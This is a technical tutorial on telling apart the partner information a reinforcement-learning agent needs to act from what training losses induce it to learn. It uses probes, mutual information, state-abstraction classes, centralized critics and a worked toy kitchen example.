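# Partner information needed for learning and partner information needed for acting: how to tell them apart when measuring what an agent knows

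## Actors, critics and what it means for an agent to know its partner

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, using rewards. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number as its reward. A training procedure then makes actions that led to high rewards more likely. The agent often acts alongside others, as when a warehouse robot works around other robots or a game-playing program has teammates. A partner is any other agent whose behaviour affects the reward or observations of the agent under study.

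Researchers who train such agents often want to know how much an agent has learned about its partner, such as how fast the partner works or what it is trying to do. They usually record the agent's internal state and train a small model to predict the partner's trait from it. If the model predicts the trait accurately, the internal state contains information about it. It is harder to determine why that information is there, because the training procedure can put partner information into an agent whose actions never use it.

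### Policy, return and value

An agent's policy assigns a probability to each available action, given what the agent has seen so far. The return is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) for each step of delay, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 to the return.

The state value V is the return the agent can expect from its present situation if it follows its policy. The action value Q is the return it can expect if it takes a particular action now and follows its policy afterwards. The advantage A = Q − V measures how much better that action is than the policy's average in the same situation.

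Most of the difficulty with partner information arises because a partner can change how well an agent will do without changing which action is best. Suppose an agent has two actions with Q values of 5 and 3 and picks each half the time. Then V is 4 and the advantages are +1 and −1. If a very good partner raises both Q values by 10, V rises to 14, but the advantages are still +1 and −1 and the same action is better.

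An agent with a partner rarely sees everything that matters. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard formal model of cooperation under this condition, the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). In this model, no agent directly sees the true state of the world. Each agent receives its own observation, all the agents act at once, the state changes, and every agent receives the same reward. Since a single observation may leave out something important, each agent chooses its action based on its history, the full record of its own past observations and actions.

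Partner traits are hidden variables in this picture. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) trains agents to cook alongside partners of differing speed, with new traits drawn at the start of each episode (one complete run of the task). The agent never observes a partner's speed directly and has to infer it from what happens. Agents of this sort usually have a recurrent network, which condenses the history into a hidden state, a list of numbers that the network recomputes at every step from the previous list and the new observation. Experimenters usually look for partner information in this hidden state.

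How does reward change a policy? One common answer is the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) ∝ E[ A(h, a) × ∇ log π(a | h, θ) ]

J is the expected return and θ is the network's adjustable weights, so ∇J(θ) is the direction of change in the weights that raises the return fastest. On the right, π(a | h, θ) is the probability that the policy gives to action a after history h, and ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would make that action more likely. A is the advantage. E is an average over the histories and actions that occur as the agent follows its policy, with earlier moments weighted more. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", because the formula leaves out a constant factor of 1 − γ, which most programmers ignore. Following this gradient makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Lyu and colleagues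 write the formula with Q in place of A. Subtracting V from Q to get A leaves the average change the same and makes estimates of it less noisy.

### Actor, critic and the information each receives

The formula requires advantages, which the agent isn't given and must estimate. Actor-critic methods therefore train two components together: an actor, which outputs actions, and a critic, which estimates expected future reward. After each step, the training procedure takes the reward, adds the critic's discounted estimate for the new situation, and subtracts its estimate for the old one. If the critic had predicted 4, the reward was 1, and the critic now predicts 5 with γ = 0.9, the result is 1 + 4.5 − 4 = 1.5. A positive result means the step went better than the critic expected, so the actor becomes more likely to repeat the action. Training also adjusts the critic to reduce its loss, which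 is the squared difference between its estimates and the returns that followed.

An actor and a critic can share layers or be separate networks. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) compares the two layouts. In the shared layout, one set of layers, the torso, turns observations into an internal representation, and two small output layers, the heads, use it to produce actions and values. In the separate layout, the actor and the critic each have a torso. When the torso is shared, the critic's loss also changes the layers that the actor's head uses, so a probe of those layers can pick up information that only the critic's head relies on.

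In most actor-critic methods the critic is used only during training, so designers can give it information that the actor never receives. With several agents, this is the best-known form of centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE), in which some components use all agents' information during training but each finished policy runs on its own observations. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) places CTDE between centralization in both training and execution and centralization in neither, and calls it the most common of the three. The term is loose, and *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies it to any use in training of information unavailable at execution, including the other agents' policies or network weights.

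A centralized critic receives information the actor lacks, such as the partner's observations or actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the textbook justification that critics may have this information as long as the policies do not rely on it, since execution does not involve the critics. This is correct about execution, but it does not address how the critic affected the actor's network during training. Deleting a critic removes its head, and its torso if it has its own, but does not reverse the changes that the critic's loss made to layers the actor still uses.

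An auxiliary loss is an extra training objective that shapes the representation without being part of the reward. Designers add one because learning from reward alone can be slow. A typical auxiliary loss trains the network to predict how its surroundings will change next, which in a multi-agent setting can mean predicting the partner's next action. When Garcin and colleagues added auxiliary objectives to their agents, the information in the representations changed, and predicting the environment's dynamics had a different effect from an objective based on differences in value.

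### Probes and bits

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a trait from an agent's internal state. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the procedure for language networks, and it carries over to agents with little change. The experimenter freezes the trained agent, runs it with many partners whose traits are known, and saves the hidden states with the correct trait labels. The experimenter then trains the probe on part of these data and tests it on the rest. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) uses probes on language models that play games, to test whether the hidden states just before a move is chosen encode variables such as the opponent's strategy.

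Bits are a better unit than accuracy for comparing the information an agent has with the information it needs, because 90% accuracy means something different for a trait with two values than for a trait with ten. The entropy of a variable, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measures uncertainty in bits. The mutual information of two variables, I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, also in bits. For example, if a partner is equally likely to be fast or slow, its speed has an entropy of 1 bit. A hidden state that always reveals the speed has 1 bit of mutual information with it, while a readout that is wrong 10% of the time for either speed has about 0.53 bits.

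Belinkov notes that training a probe estimates the mutual information between the state and the trait. The estimate can be too low or too high. A weak probe misses information that a better one would find, so a low score does not prove that the information is absent. A powerful probe can score well by memorizing its training examples. One remedy for this is a control task, in which the probe learns random labels from the same states. If a probe scores 90% on the real trait and 85% on random labels, most of the 90% comes from the probe's ability to memorize labels, and very little from information in the agent's state.

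### Three reasons a trait can be readable

If the checks come out well and a simple probe can read the partner's speed from the agent's hidden state, one possible reason is that the agent's actions depend on that speed. The agent leaves the chopping to fast partners and does it alone when its partner is slow. This is what most people picture when they hear that an agent models its partner.

An experimenter has to specify which output counts as the agent's action before testing whether anything affects it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a one-bit example about a network choosing between two answers, which applies equally well to actions. Let the partner's trait Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the hidden state contain Z exactly. The network gives its first action a score of 0 and its second a score of Z − 2, which is either −2 or −1. An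 agent that takes the top-scoring action always takes the first, so it behaves the same way with every partner, although anyone who inspects the second score can tell the partners apart perfectly. If the agent instead samples its action using softmax probabilities computed from the scores, it takes the second action about 12% of the time when Z is 0 and 27% when Z is 1, so the same network's actions now depend on the trait.

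Another possible reason is that training rewarded the network for representing the trait even though its actions don't use it. A critic has to predict returns, and a partner that raises every return by the same amount changes the correct prediction but not the correct action. Garcin and colleagues give an example without a partner, in which an agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The smallest representation that suffices for the actor has two states, "accept" and "reject". The critic's has to distinguish situations with different expected returns, which depend on how many parts are still to come. That number doesn't help the agent judge the current part, so the critic's minimal representation doesn't contain enough information to choose the right action. If returns depended on a partner's speed instead of the number of parts left, the critic would need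 to track the partner even though the actor would not. A loss for predicting the partner's behaviour rewards representing the partner more directly. The incentive may also have existed only early in training, since weights shaped then can persist long after it is gone.

It is also possible that neither is true. Information about the partner enters through the observations, and a network with spare capacity may retain it even if it has no use. The clearest demonstration comes from language networks in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020), which trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense. Tense could not help with that task because it never varied. A probe still read tense from one of the recurrent networks with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The probe scored 82.9% on the same network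 after training on an equal amount of mixed-tense data.

Much of this came from word vectors that the networks had inherited from earlier training on other text. In a companion experiment with the full training set, starting from random word vectors cut the tense score for that type of network from 82.5% to 61.4%, which is still above chance. In an artificial task, the networks also encoded a property that the experimenters had added to the data as noise. These networks were small, and their probes had a hidden layer of 200 units, so they could extract more than the simplest linear probe. The size of the effect in a reinforcement-learning agent has to be measured case by case. Belinkov's review gives a reason to expect some effect nearly everywhere, because several studies found that probes recover significant information even from networks with random weights.

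### Why the reason matters

The claim that an agent models its partner beyond what its task requires is about surplus partner knowledge, meaning partner information in the agent beyond the minimum it needs to choose optimal actions. This surplus interests people because the agent seems to have developed it without being trained to. But the critic's loss may have required that information, in which case the surplus is a result of the training objective. And if a random network of the same shape yields the same reading, the reading shows only that the partner was visible. Only the unexplained surplus, the part that the training losses don't account for either, could be evidence that the agent developed partner knowledge without being trained to, and incidental leakage must first be subtracted from it.

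People who know the literature on probes can easily make this mistake, because its standard warning covers only half of the problem. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls it well established that probes measure whether information is available, not whether the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for examining networks, lists "the model uses this property" among the claims that a probe cannot support, and recommends following up with interventions on the internal state. Those interventions can separate the information an agent uses to act from the information it doesn't. They cannot show which of the unused information was rewarded in training and which merely leaked in. That requires examining how the agent was made, since two different training histories could in principle produce the same weights.

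A sensible order of work starts with the steps that take the least effort and compute. The experimenter first works out from the task alone how much partner information acting, valuing and predicting each require. A toy kitchen with two cooks is enough to show the calculation. The next step is to check the training code for what the critic received, which layers it shared with the actor and which auxiliary losses were running. The experimenter then tests the trained agent by altering the partner information inside it and watching whether its actions change. Control agents, trained afresh with one source of partner information removed, come last because they take the most compute; Mon-Williams and colleagues used 225 GPU-hours to train the policies for their three experiments. These controls also depend on the earlier steps, since the experimenter has to establish that the critic has an incentive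 to track a partner's speed before removing that incentive.

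## Working out what acting, valuing and predicting each require

To calculate how much partner information a task requires, an experimenter needs a list of the kinds of partner and the reward each action earns with each kind.

### A kitchen with sixteen partners

In the toy kitchen, the agent works with one partner and makes one decision, whether to give the partner job A or job B. The episode then ends. Every partner has four traits with two possible values each: the job it is better at (A or B), its pace (fast or slow), the side it steps to when the cooks meet (left or right), and the colour of its name tag (red or blue). All 16 combinations are equally likely, so the traits are independent and each has an entropy of 1 bit. We assume that the agent sees all four traits before it decides.

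A fast partner earns the team 10 on its better job and 6 on the other, while a slow partner earns 4 and 0. The side-stepping habit and the name tag don't affect the reward, so the table needs only four rows.

| Partner | Reward for job A | Reward for job B | Value if the agent acts optimally | Value if the agent always assigns A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, better at A | 10 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Fast, better at B | 6 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
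| Slow, better at A | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Slow, better at B | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Grouping partners by their correct output shows how much partner information that output requires. A network that always gets the output right has to tell the groups apart, but it can treat all partners within a group alike. The requirement in bits is the entropy of the group label.

To act, the agent only needs to distinguish partners who should get job A from those who should get job B, so the acting requirement is 1 bit, the partner's better job. An agent with that bit earns 7 on average, while an agent that knows nothing about its partner earns 5 however it chooses. Knowing the partner's pace as well does not increase the average, because slow and fast partners alike should get their better job.

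Under the optimal policy, every partner gets its better job, so the state value under that policy, V*, depends only on the partner's pace. It is 10 with a fast partner and 4 with a slow one. A critic that estimates V* therefore needs only the pace, while the actor needs only the better job. The critic's loss gives a strong incentive to learn the pace. Without it, the critic's best estimate is always 7, which is off by 3 with every partner and gives an average squared error of 9. Knowing the pace reduces that error to 0.

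Q* gives the value of both jobs, and no two rows of the table have the same pair of rewards. An agent that learns Q* therefore needs to know both traits, or 2 bits. The advantage under the optimal policy is 0 for the better job and −4 for the other at either pace, so learning it requires knowing only which job is better. This depends on the rewards. If slow partners earned 4 and 2, the wrong job would have an advantage of −2 with them and −4 with fast partners, and the agent would need to know the pace too.

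An added loss for predicting which way the partner will step requires the side-stepping habit and nothing else. No output requires the name tag.

Suppose an experimenter trains an agent with a state-value critic and a side-step prediction loss on one shared torso, and a probe then recovers all four traits perfectly. The agent has 4 bits of partner information and needs 1 to act, so its surplus partner knowledge is 3 bits. The critic's loss explains why the agent represents the pace, and the prediction loss explains why it represents the habit. Both traits belong to the learning requirement, which is the partner information that the training losses reward the agent for representing at some point in training. The remaining bit, the name tag, is unexplained surplus.

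### The requirement shifts during training

A critic estimates returns under the agent's current policy, which is suboptimal for most of training. For example, a half-trained agent that always assigns job A has values of 10, 6, 4 and 0, as shown in the last column of the table. All four differ, so an accurate critic now needs information about which job is better as well as the pace.

Let q_A be the probability that the agent gives job A to a partner who is better at A, and q_B the probability that it gives job B to a partner who is better at B. At any stage of training, the value is 6 + 4q with a fast partner and 4q with a slow one, where q is q_A or q_B depending on the partner. For partners of the same pace, the values therefore differ by 4(q_A − q_B). An untrained agent that picks jobs at random has q_A = q_B = 0.5, so its values are 8 and 2 and depend only on the pace. The always-A agent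 has q_A = 1 and q_B = 0, and its critic has an extra squared error of 4 if it ignores which job the partner is better at. At the optimum both probabilities are 1, so ignoring this adds no error. The value requirement therefore rises from 1 bit to 2 and then returns to 1.

In this kitchen the shift does not affect the surplus, because the actor needs to know the partner's better job anyway. It would matter if a trait affected only badly chosen jobs. Suppose some fast partners are clumsy and earn 2 on their worse job instead of 6. An optimal agent never gives them that job, so neither its actions nor its values depend on clumsiness. The always-A agent's values do depend on it, because a clumsy partner who is better at B earns it 2 and a careful one earns it 6. If the finished network still encodes clumsiness, an experimenter who calculated the requirement from the optimal policy alone would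 count it as unexplained. Repeating the calculation for policies saved at several points in training would address this.

Researchers have studied the requirements for learning a good policy far more than those for evaluating a given one. *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) introduces separate conditions for when a variable is irrelevant to estimating one policy's value from data collected under another. A critic's task is closer to evaluating a policy than to finding the best action, so results about learning the optimal policy do not establish what a critic needs.

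Real agents have to infer a partner's traits from behaviour, and the resulting uncertainty also adds to the information needed to estimate value. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that a fast partner is better at A. It should assign A and can expect 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. If the evidence only just favours A, the agent should still assign A but can expect little more than 8. The agent only needs to know which job the evidence favours to choose an action, but it also needs to know how strong the evidence is to estimate the value. A probe that decodes the agent's confidence about the better job may therefore be detecting information that only the critic needed.

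### Classes of state abstraction

The kitchen is a special case of a general theory about single agents in a Markov decision process (MDP). In an MDP the agent sees the full state, and the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The theory also applies when the agent has a partner whose traits fix its behaviour, because an experimenter can treat the partner as part of the environment and its traits as part of the state.

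A state abstraction merges states into groups, so that the agent sees only which group it is in. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, call one abstraction finer than another if any two states merged by the first are also merged by the second. They prove that a policy which sees only the groups must act the same way in all the states of a group. Their "minimal control" abstraction still allows the best policy, but coarsening it further would lose reward. In the kitchen, this abstraction groups partners by better job. The acting requirement is the information in such an abstraction.

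*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) groups earlier proposals into five classes according to what the merged states must have in common. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same researchers, restates the classes and the main results about them. The table below lists the classes from finest to coarsest and adds what each requires in the kitchen. The last column concerns Q-learning, which estimates Q* from experience and then takes the action with the highest estimate.

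| Class | What merged states must share | Traits required in the kitchen | Result of Q-learning on the merged states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Rewards, and probabilities of reaching each other group | Better job, pace | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Qπ | Action values under every policy | Better job, pace | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Q* | Optimal action values | Better job, pace | Converges to an optimal policy |
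| a* | An optimal action and its value | Better job, pace | May not converge unless the policy that collects the data stays fixed, but the highest-valued actions are optimal either way |
| π* | An optimal action | Better job | Can converge to a suboptimal policy |

The definition of the model class follows Hanna's lecture slides at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, which give bisimulation as another name for it. Even under this class, an agent can ignore the side-stepping habit, because the habit never affects reward. A loss for predicting side-steps therefore rewards information that none of the five classes requires.

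If two fast partners are both better at job A but one is clumsy and the other careful, the best action is the same with either and is worth 10, so an a* abstraction can merge them. A Q* abstraction has to keep them separate because job B earns 2 with one and 6 with the other.

Walsh and colleagues built a grid world in which these three classes all differ. The state consists of the agent's horizontal position X and vertical position Y, a colour and a counter. One action changes the colour and carries a penalty that rises with the current colour. The Q* abstraction needs X, Y and the colour, because the colour determines that penalty. The a* abstraction needs only X and Y, and the π* abstraction only X. None of them needs the counter, which plays the same role as the name tag. An optimal policy that depends only on X exists, but when the agent plans with X alone, standard methods return a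 policy that is suboptimal in the full grid world.

Li and colleagues' results imply that if a representation can express Q*, Q-learning on it converges to the same solution as on the full state. AIhub's *Which mutual information representation learning objectives are sufficient for control* (2022) uses this sufficient condition to test learned representations. A representation may fail the test and still support a good policy. These guarantees cover Q-learning and planning but do not directly cover actor-critic training, where the outcome also depends on how the critic's estimates enter the actor's update.

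All five classes require exact equality, which almost never holds between real partners. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) observe that exact abstractions cannot merge any situations when no two are identical, and they study approximate versions. An experimenter with measured returns also has to choose a tolerance, such as treating two partners as equal if merging them would add less than 0.1 to the critic's squared error. The number of bits required then depends on the tolerance, so any write-up should report both.

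### A variable that only learning needs

In the one-decision kitchen, knowing the pace lowers the critic's loss, but the actor could learn without it. Returns would be noisier, because they would vary with the pace in ways the critic couldn't predict, but the better job would still return 4 points more on average. In tasks with more than one decision, however, leaving out a variable that the final policy doesn't use can make the agent learn the wrong policy.

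The standard example comes from *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005). It has four states, defined by two binary variables X and Y, and two actions, called solid and dashed here after the arrows in the paper's diagram. When X = 0, the solid action gives a reward of 0 and leads to a state with X = 1 where either action gives 3. The dashed action gives a reward of 1 and leads to the other state with X = 1, where solid gives 0 and dashed gives 1. The episode ends after the second action.

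Taking solid first gives the best total, 3. An agent can get this total while ignoring Y by following the rule "solid when X = 0, dashed when X = 1". Jong and Stone call a variable like Y "policy irrelevant".

Suppose a Q-learning agent sees only X. Both states with X = 1 look the same to it, so it learns a single value v for them. When X = 0, it compares 0 + v for solid with 1 + v for dashed, so dashed looks better by 1 whatever v is. The agent takes dashed, lands in the lower-reward state, takes dashed again and earns 1 + 1 = 2 instead of 3. Q-learning on X alone therefore can't find the best policy, even though that policy depends only on X.

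The same example can describe a partner, where X is the stage of the shift and Y is whether the partner is tired. The agent can rush the first dish, which earns 1 point and tires the partner, or wait, which earns nothing and leaves the partner rested. A rested partner then earns 3 points whatever the agent does, while a tired one earns at most 1. Once trained, an agent that always waits doesn't need to check whether its partner is tired, but it needed that distinction during training to learn that waiting earns more.

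Jong and Stone credit the general point to Andrew McCallum. In a section on the distinctions necessary for learning, McCallum's 1995 thesis, *Reinforcement Learning with Selective Perception and Hidden State*, uses a maze to show that the distinctions sufficient to represent the optimal policy may not be sufficient to learn it. The algorithm he introduced in *Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory* splits an internal state only when the split helps the agent predict future reward. In the kitchen, that rule would separate fast partners from slow ones, since their rewards differ, even though the best action never depends on pace.

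Vereecken and colleagues explain the failure as a loss of the Markov property. In their example, merging two states makes the outcome of the next action depend on which action came before. The merged state has no single correct set of transition probabilities, so a learner has to average over the transitions it has experienced. The same happens in Jong and Stone's domain, where v depends on how often the agent arrived by each route.

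Whether the agent needs the variable to learn depends on how it estimates returns. Walsh and colleagues remark that policy search may still work where Q-learning on a π* abstraction fails, and it does in Jong and Stone's domain. Suppose an agent that sees only X plays whole episodes and compares total rewards. Solid first earns 3 with either second action, while dashed first earns 2 or 1, so the agent will choose solid. If an actor instead learns from a critic's estimate for the next situation, and that critic sees only X, the critic adds the same v to both first actions and the actor learns to take dashed. An experimenter therefore has to know whether training used full returns or critic estimates before deciding that the agent could have learned without some piece of partner information.

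Jong and Stone's solution was to hide the irrelevant variable only inside temporary sub-policies. The learner that chose among these sub-policies and the ordinary actions still saw every variable, so it could avoid a sub-policy in states where ignoring the variable did harm.

### The same split in larger tasks

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found the same difference between actor and critic in a video game as in the kitchen. They compare two levels of Ninja, a game in the Procgen benchmark, whose levels are generated automatically. The opening scenes have the same layout of agent, bombs and platform and differ only in colours and background, and the best action in both is to move right. A standard agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50, and the only reward is 10 at the goal. With a discount factor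 of 0.99, for example, the opening scene is worth about 7.9 in the short level and 6.1 in the long one.

The opening scene gives no real clue to the level's length, so the network can predict the value only by recognizing the level. The short level has a black background and the long one a blue background, so the network can learn to associate black with a higher value. The background predicts the value without causing it, and only because the agent trains on a fixed set of levels (200 in Raileanu and Fergus's experiments). They propose training the policy network to predict advantages instead of values, since an action's advantage varies less with the number of steps remaining.

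The same thing can happen to the kitchen's name tag. No output requires the tag when all 16 partners are equally likely. But suppose the agent trains with only four partners, and the two fast ones happen to wear red. The tag now predicts the value, so an agent that sees the tag before seeing the partner work can use it to lower its critic's loss. The learning requirement has to come from the partners the agent actually trained with, in the proportions it met them, rather than from the population the designer had in mind.

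Partner information can also matter only at some moments. Jong and Stone tested this in the Taxi domain, where a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid collects a passenger from one of four landmarks and drives to another. They trained 25 agents and tested, at each square, whether some action was best regardless of the destination. While the passenger was waiting, the destination did not affect the best action on any square. Once the passenger was in the taxi, it mattered on all but four squares, where driving north was always right. The value, however, depends on the destination from the start, because every step loses 1 point and a longer trip takes more steps.

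The taxi can see the destination at any time, so it doesn't need to remember it. An agent with a partner often does need to remember what it has seen, because a trait may show only in the partner's first few moves and matter much later. For such an agent, the acting requirement at a given step includes anything that its later actions will need and its later observations won't supply. An experimenter who looks only at the current action would count this stored information as surplus.

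### Ties and exploration

A task can have several optimal policies that need different information. Suppose fast partners earned 10 on either job. An agent could still give every partner its better job, which takes 1 bit. It could also give job A to every fast partner and the better job to each slow one. Its actions would then depend on pace as well, but would carry only 0.81 bits, the entropy of a three-to-one split, because three quarters of partners would get job A. An agent that tossed a coin for fast partners and gave slow ones their better job would need only 0.5 bits.

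Jong and Stone's definition deals with ties by asking only that *some* optimal policy ignore the variable. For a variable Y in a state s, the condition is:

∃a ∀s′ ∀a′: Q*(s′, a) ≥ Q*(s′, a′)

Here s′ runs over all states that match s in everything except Y, and a′ over all actions. The condition means that the same action is among the best whatever value Y takes. By the same logic, the acting requirement is the minimum over all optimal policies. An agent that follows a more demanding optimal policy does use the extra partner information, but the task does not require it.

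Ties are hard to recognize in learned values. In the richer state of Jong and Stone's small domain, both actions are worth exactly 3, but one run of Q-learning estimated them at 3.00 and 2.60, which would make Y seem necessary. Jong and Stone therefore trained 25 times and tested whether the estimates consistently favoured one action. The p-values for Y were 0.731 and 0.367, above the rejection threshold of 0.05, so they kept the hypothesis that Y was irrelevant. They rejected the same hypothesis for X, where the p-values were 0.001 or less. The method can make mistakes in larger tasks. Of four abstractions it found in Taxi, Jong and Stone's slides mark one as good, two as testing or classification errors and one as task-specific.

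Exploration can raise the acting requirement, because exploratory actions lead to situations that an optimal agent never reaches. Suppose the kitchen agent could take back a wrong assignment, which would raise the reward from 6 to 8 with a fast partner but lower it from 0 to −1 with a slow one. An agent that always assigns the right job never faces this choice, but one that explores by assigning the wrong job in a tenth of its episodes needs to know its partner's pace to choose well.

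Randomness in the policy can have a similar effect even with a single decision. Many algorithms add an entropy bonus, which rewards random action choice. In the kitchen, the best policy with such a bonus chooses each job with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where τ is the weight of the bonus. With τ = 2, a partner gets its better job 88% of the time at either pace, because the values of the two jobs differ by 4 in both cases. If slow partners earned 4 and 2, they would get their better job only 73% of the time. Computing the policy's probabilities would then require knowing the partner's pace, although finding its most likely action would not.

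An agent can also get by with too little information as long as nothing disturbs its routine. *Bad Habits* (2023) gives the example of someone who flips the light switch when leaving a room without checking whether the light is on. The paper calls the cause policy confounding. An agent's own behaviour creates regularities in what it observes, and habits built on them fail when something forces the agent off its usual path. In Jong and Stone's domain, an agent that always takes the solid action first reaches only one of the two states with X = 1, so Y never varies for it at the second step. An experimenter should state whether the acting requirement covers only the situations the optimal policy reaches, those that occurred in training, or every possible situation.

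### Counting bits when traits overlap

In the kitchen the traits are independent, so their bits can be added. Among real partners, traits tend to be correlated, so adding or subtracting the bits for separate traits gives wrong answers.

The problem already arises when an experimenter tests which traits the agent needs. Jong and Stone point out that if a task contains two copies of an essential variable, each copy is irrelevant given the other, but the agent still needs one of them. Suppose every partner who is better at A wears a red tag and every partner who is better at B wears a blue one. An agent that knows either the tag or the partner's better job doesn't need the other. An experimenter who tested one trait at a time would conclude that the agent needs neither, but it would earn 5 instead of 7 if it knew neither.

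Overlap also distorts probe results. Suppose the name tag matches the pace for 90% of partners, with red for fast and blue for slow, and an agent's hidden state contains only the pace. A probe can then predict the tag correctly 90% of the time, which amounts to about 0.53 bits, but all of that information comes from the pace.

Subtracting the number of bits required from the number an agent has does not show whether it has the right ones. In the original kitchen with independent traits, an agent whose hidden state contains the better job and the name tag has 2 bits of partner information. An actor and a V* critic together also require 2 bits, the better job and the pace. The difference is 0, even though the agent lacks the pace and has the name tag, which neither the actor nor the critic requires.

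The right quantity is the information that the hidden state gives about the partner once everything required is already known:

I(Z;P | T) = H(P | T) − H(P | Z, T)

Z is the hidden state, P is the partner's full set of traits, and T is the joint requirement, the group label that results from combining all the required distinctions. H(P | T) is the uncertainty about the partner that remains when T is known, and H(P | Z, T) is the uncertainty that remains when Z is also known. If T contains only the acting requirement, the formula gives the surplus partner knowledge. If T also contains the learning requirement, it gives the unexplained surplus, which still includes any incidental leakage.

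For the agent that has the better job and the name tag, T is the better job and the pace, and the formula gives 1 bit, which is the information in the tag. For the agent that has only the pace, among partners whose tags match their pace 90% of the time, the formula gives 0 bits. If this agent's state also contained the exact tag, the formula would give 0.47 bits, which is the information in the tag that the pace does not predict.

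To estimate the quantity, an experimenter can train one probe to predict the partner's traits from T alone and another to predict them from T and the hidden state. The estimate is the difference between their average losses on new data, measured in bits. It is reliable only if both probes are close to the best possible. The probes should also predict the traits jointly. If a hidden state recorded only whether a partner was either fast and better at A or slow and better at B, it would give 0 bits about the better job alone and 0 bits about the pace alone, but 1 bit about the two together.

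No calculation can separate two traits that overlap completely. If every fast partner wears a red tag and every slow partner a blue one, the pace determines the tag, and the formula gives 0 for the tag whether the agent's hidden state follows the pace, the tag or both. The experimenter then has to test the agent with new partners that break the pattern, such as slow partners with red tags, and see which trait the hidden state follows.

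## Checking what a centralized critic knows and what reaches the policy

So far the kitchen agent has seen all four of its partner's traits. Suppose now that the actor sees only a clue to which job its partner is better at, and that the clue is right 80% of the time regardless of the other traits. The actor can't see the partner's pace, side-stepping habit or name tag, but a centralized critic sees all four traits during training. Every update to the actor then depends on the critic's output, so an experimenter who probes the agent needs to know how much of the critic's information about the partner can reach the actor. This section assumes that the critic has its own network, because if the two shared a torso, the critic's loss would directly change the actor's layers.

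### Averaging over what the actor cannot see

Let h be the actor's history, a its action and x the partner details that only the critic receives. The critic estimates Q(h, x, a), the expected return given all three. The policy gradient requires Q(h, a), the expected return given only the history and the action. The second is an average of the first:

Q(h, a) = Σₓ p(x | h) Q(h, x, a)

Here p(x | h) is the probability of the details given the history. The action doesn't appear in it because the actor chose the action from h alone, so the choice reveals nothing further about x. Putting the critic's values into the gradient gives:

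E[ Q(h, x, a) ∇ log π(a | h) ] = E[ Σₓ p(x | h) Q(h, x, a) ∇ log π(a | h) ] = E[ Q(h, a) ∇ log π(a | h) ]

The term ∇ log π(a | h) is the same for every x, so we can average Q over x before multiplying. The result is the gradient the actor would get from a critic that saw only h.

In the kitchen, a partner is better at job A with probability 0.8 after clue A, and is fast or slow with equal probability. The critic's values for job A are 10, 6, 4 and 0, depending on the partner, and their weighted average is 0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 6.2. The same sum for job B gives 3.8. The clue is wrong in a fifth of episodes, where the critic correctly gives job B the higher value and the updates push the actor towards B. Updates from the other four fifths push it towards A. The actor cannot tell the two kinds of episode apart, so it learns to follow the clue but learns nothing about whether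 a particular partner is slow.

*Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) proves this result for critics that receive the other agents' histories and actions. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2022) proves it for a single agent whose critic receives its history and the true state of the world. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) extends it to any extra signal that depends on the state, so that signal could be a partner's pace alone. All three results assume the critic has already learned the correct values. Real critics lag behind a changing policy, and Lyu and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic.

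### Where the variance goes

The four values of job A after clue A have a variance of 11.56. Pace accounts for 9 of this, because the average is 9.2 with fast partners and 3.2 with slow ones, each 3 from the overall average. The remaining 2.56 arises because the clue is sometimes wrong.

The table shows four numbers that a training procedure could use to weight the update after the agent assigns job A. The last two rows assume an untrained actor that picks each job half the time.

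| Weight on the update | Fast, better at A | Fast, better at B | Slow, better at A | Slow, better at B | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of this partner after clue A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | | |
| Q from a critic that sees only the clue | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 0 |
| Q from a critic that sees every trait | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 6.2 | 11.56 |
| Actual return minus a baseline that sees the clue | 5 | 1 | −1 | −5 | 1.2 | 11.56 |
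| Actual return minus a baseline that sees the clue and the pace | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 1.2 | 2.56 |

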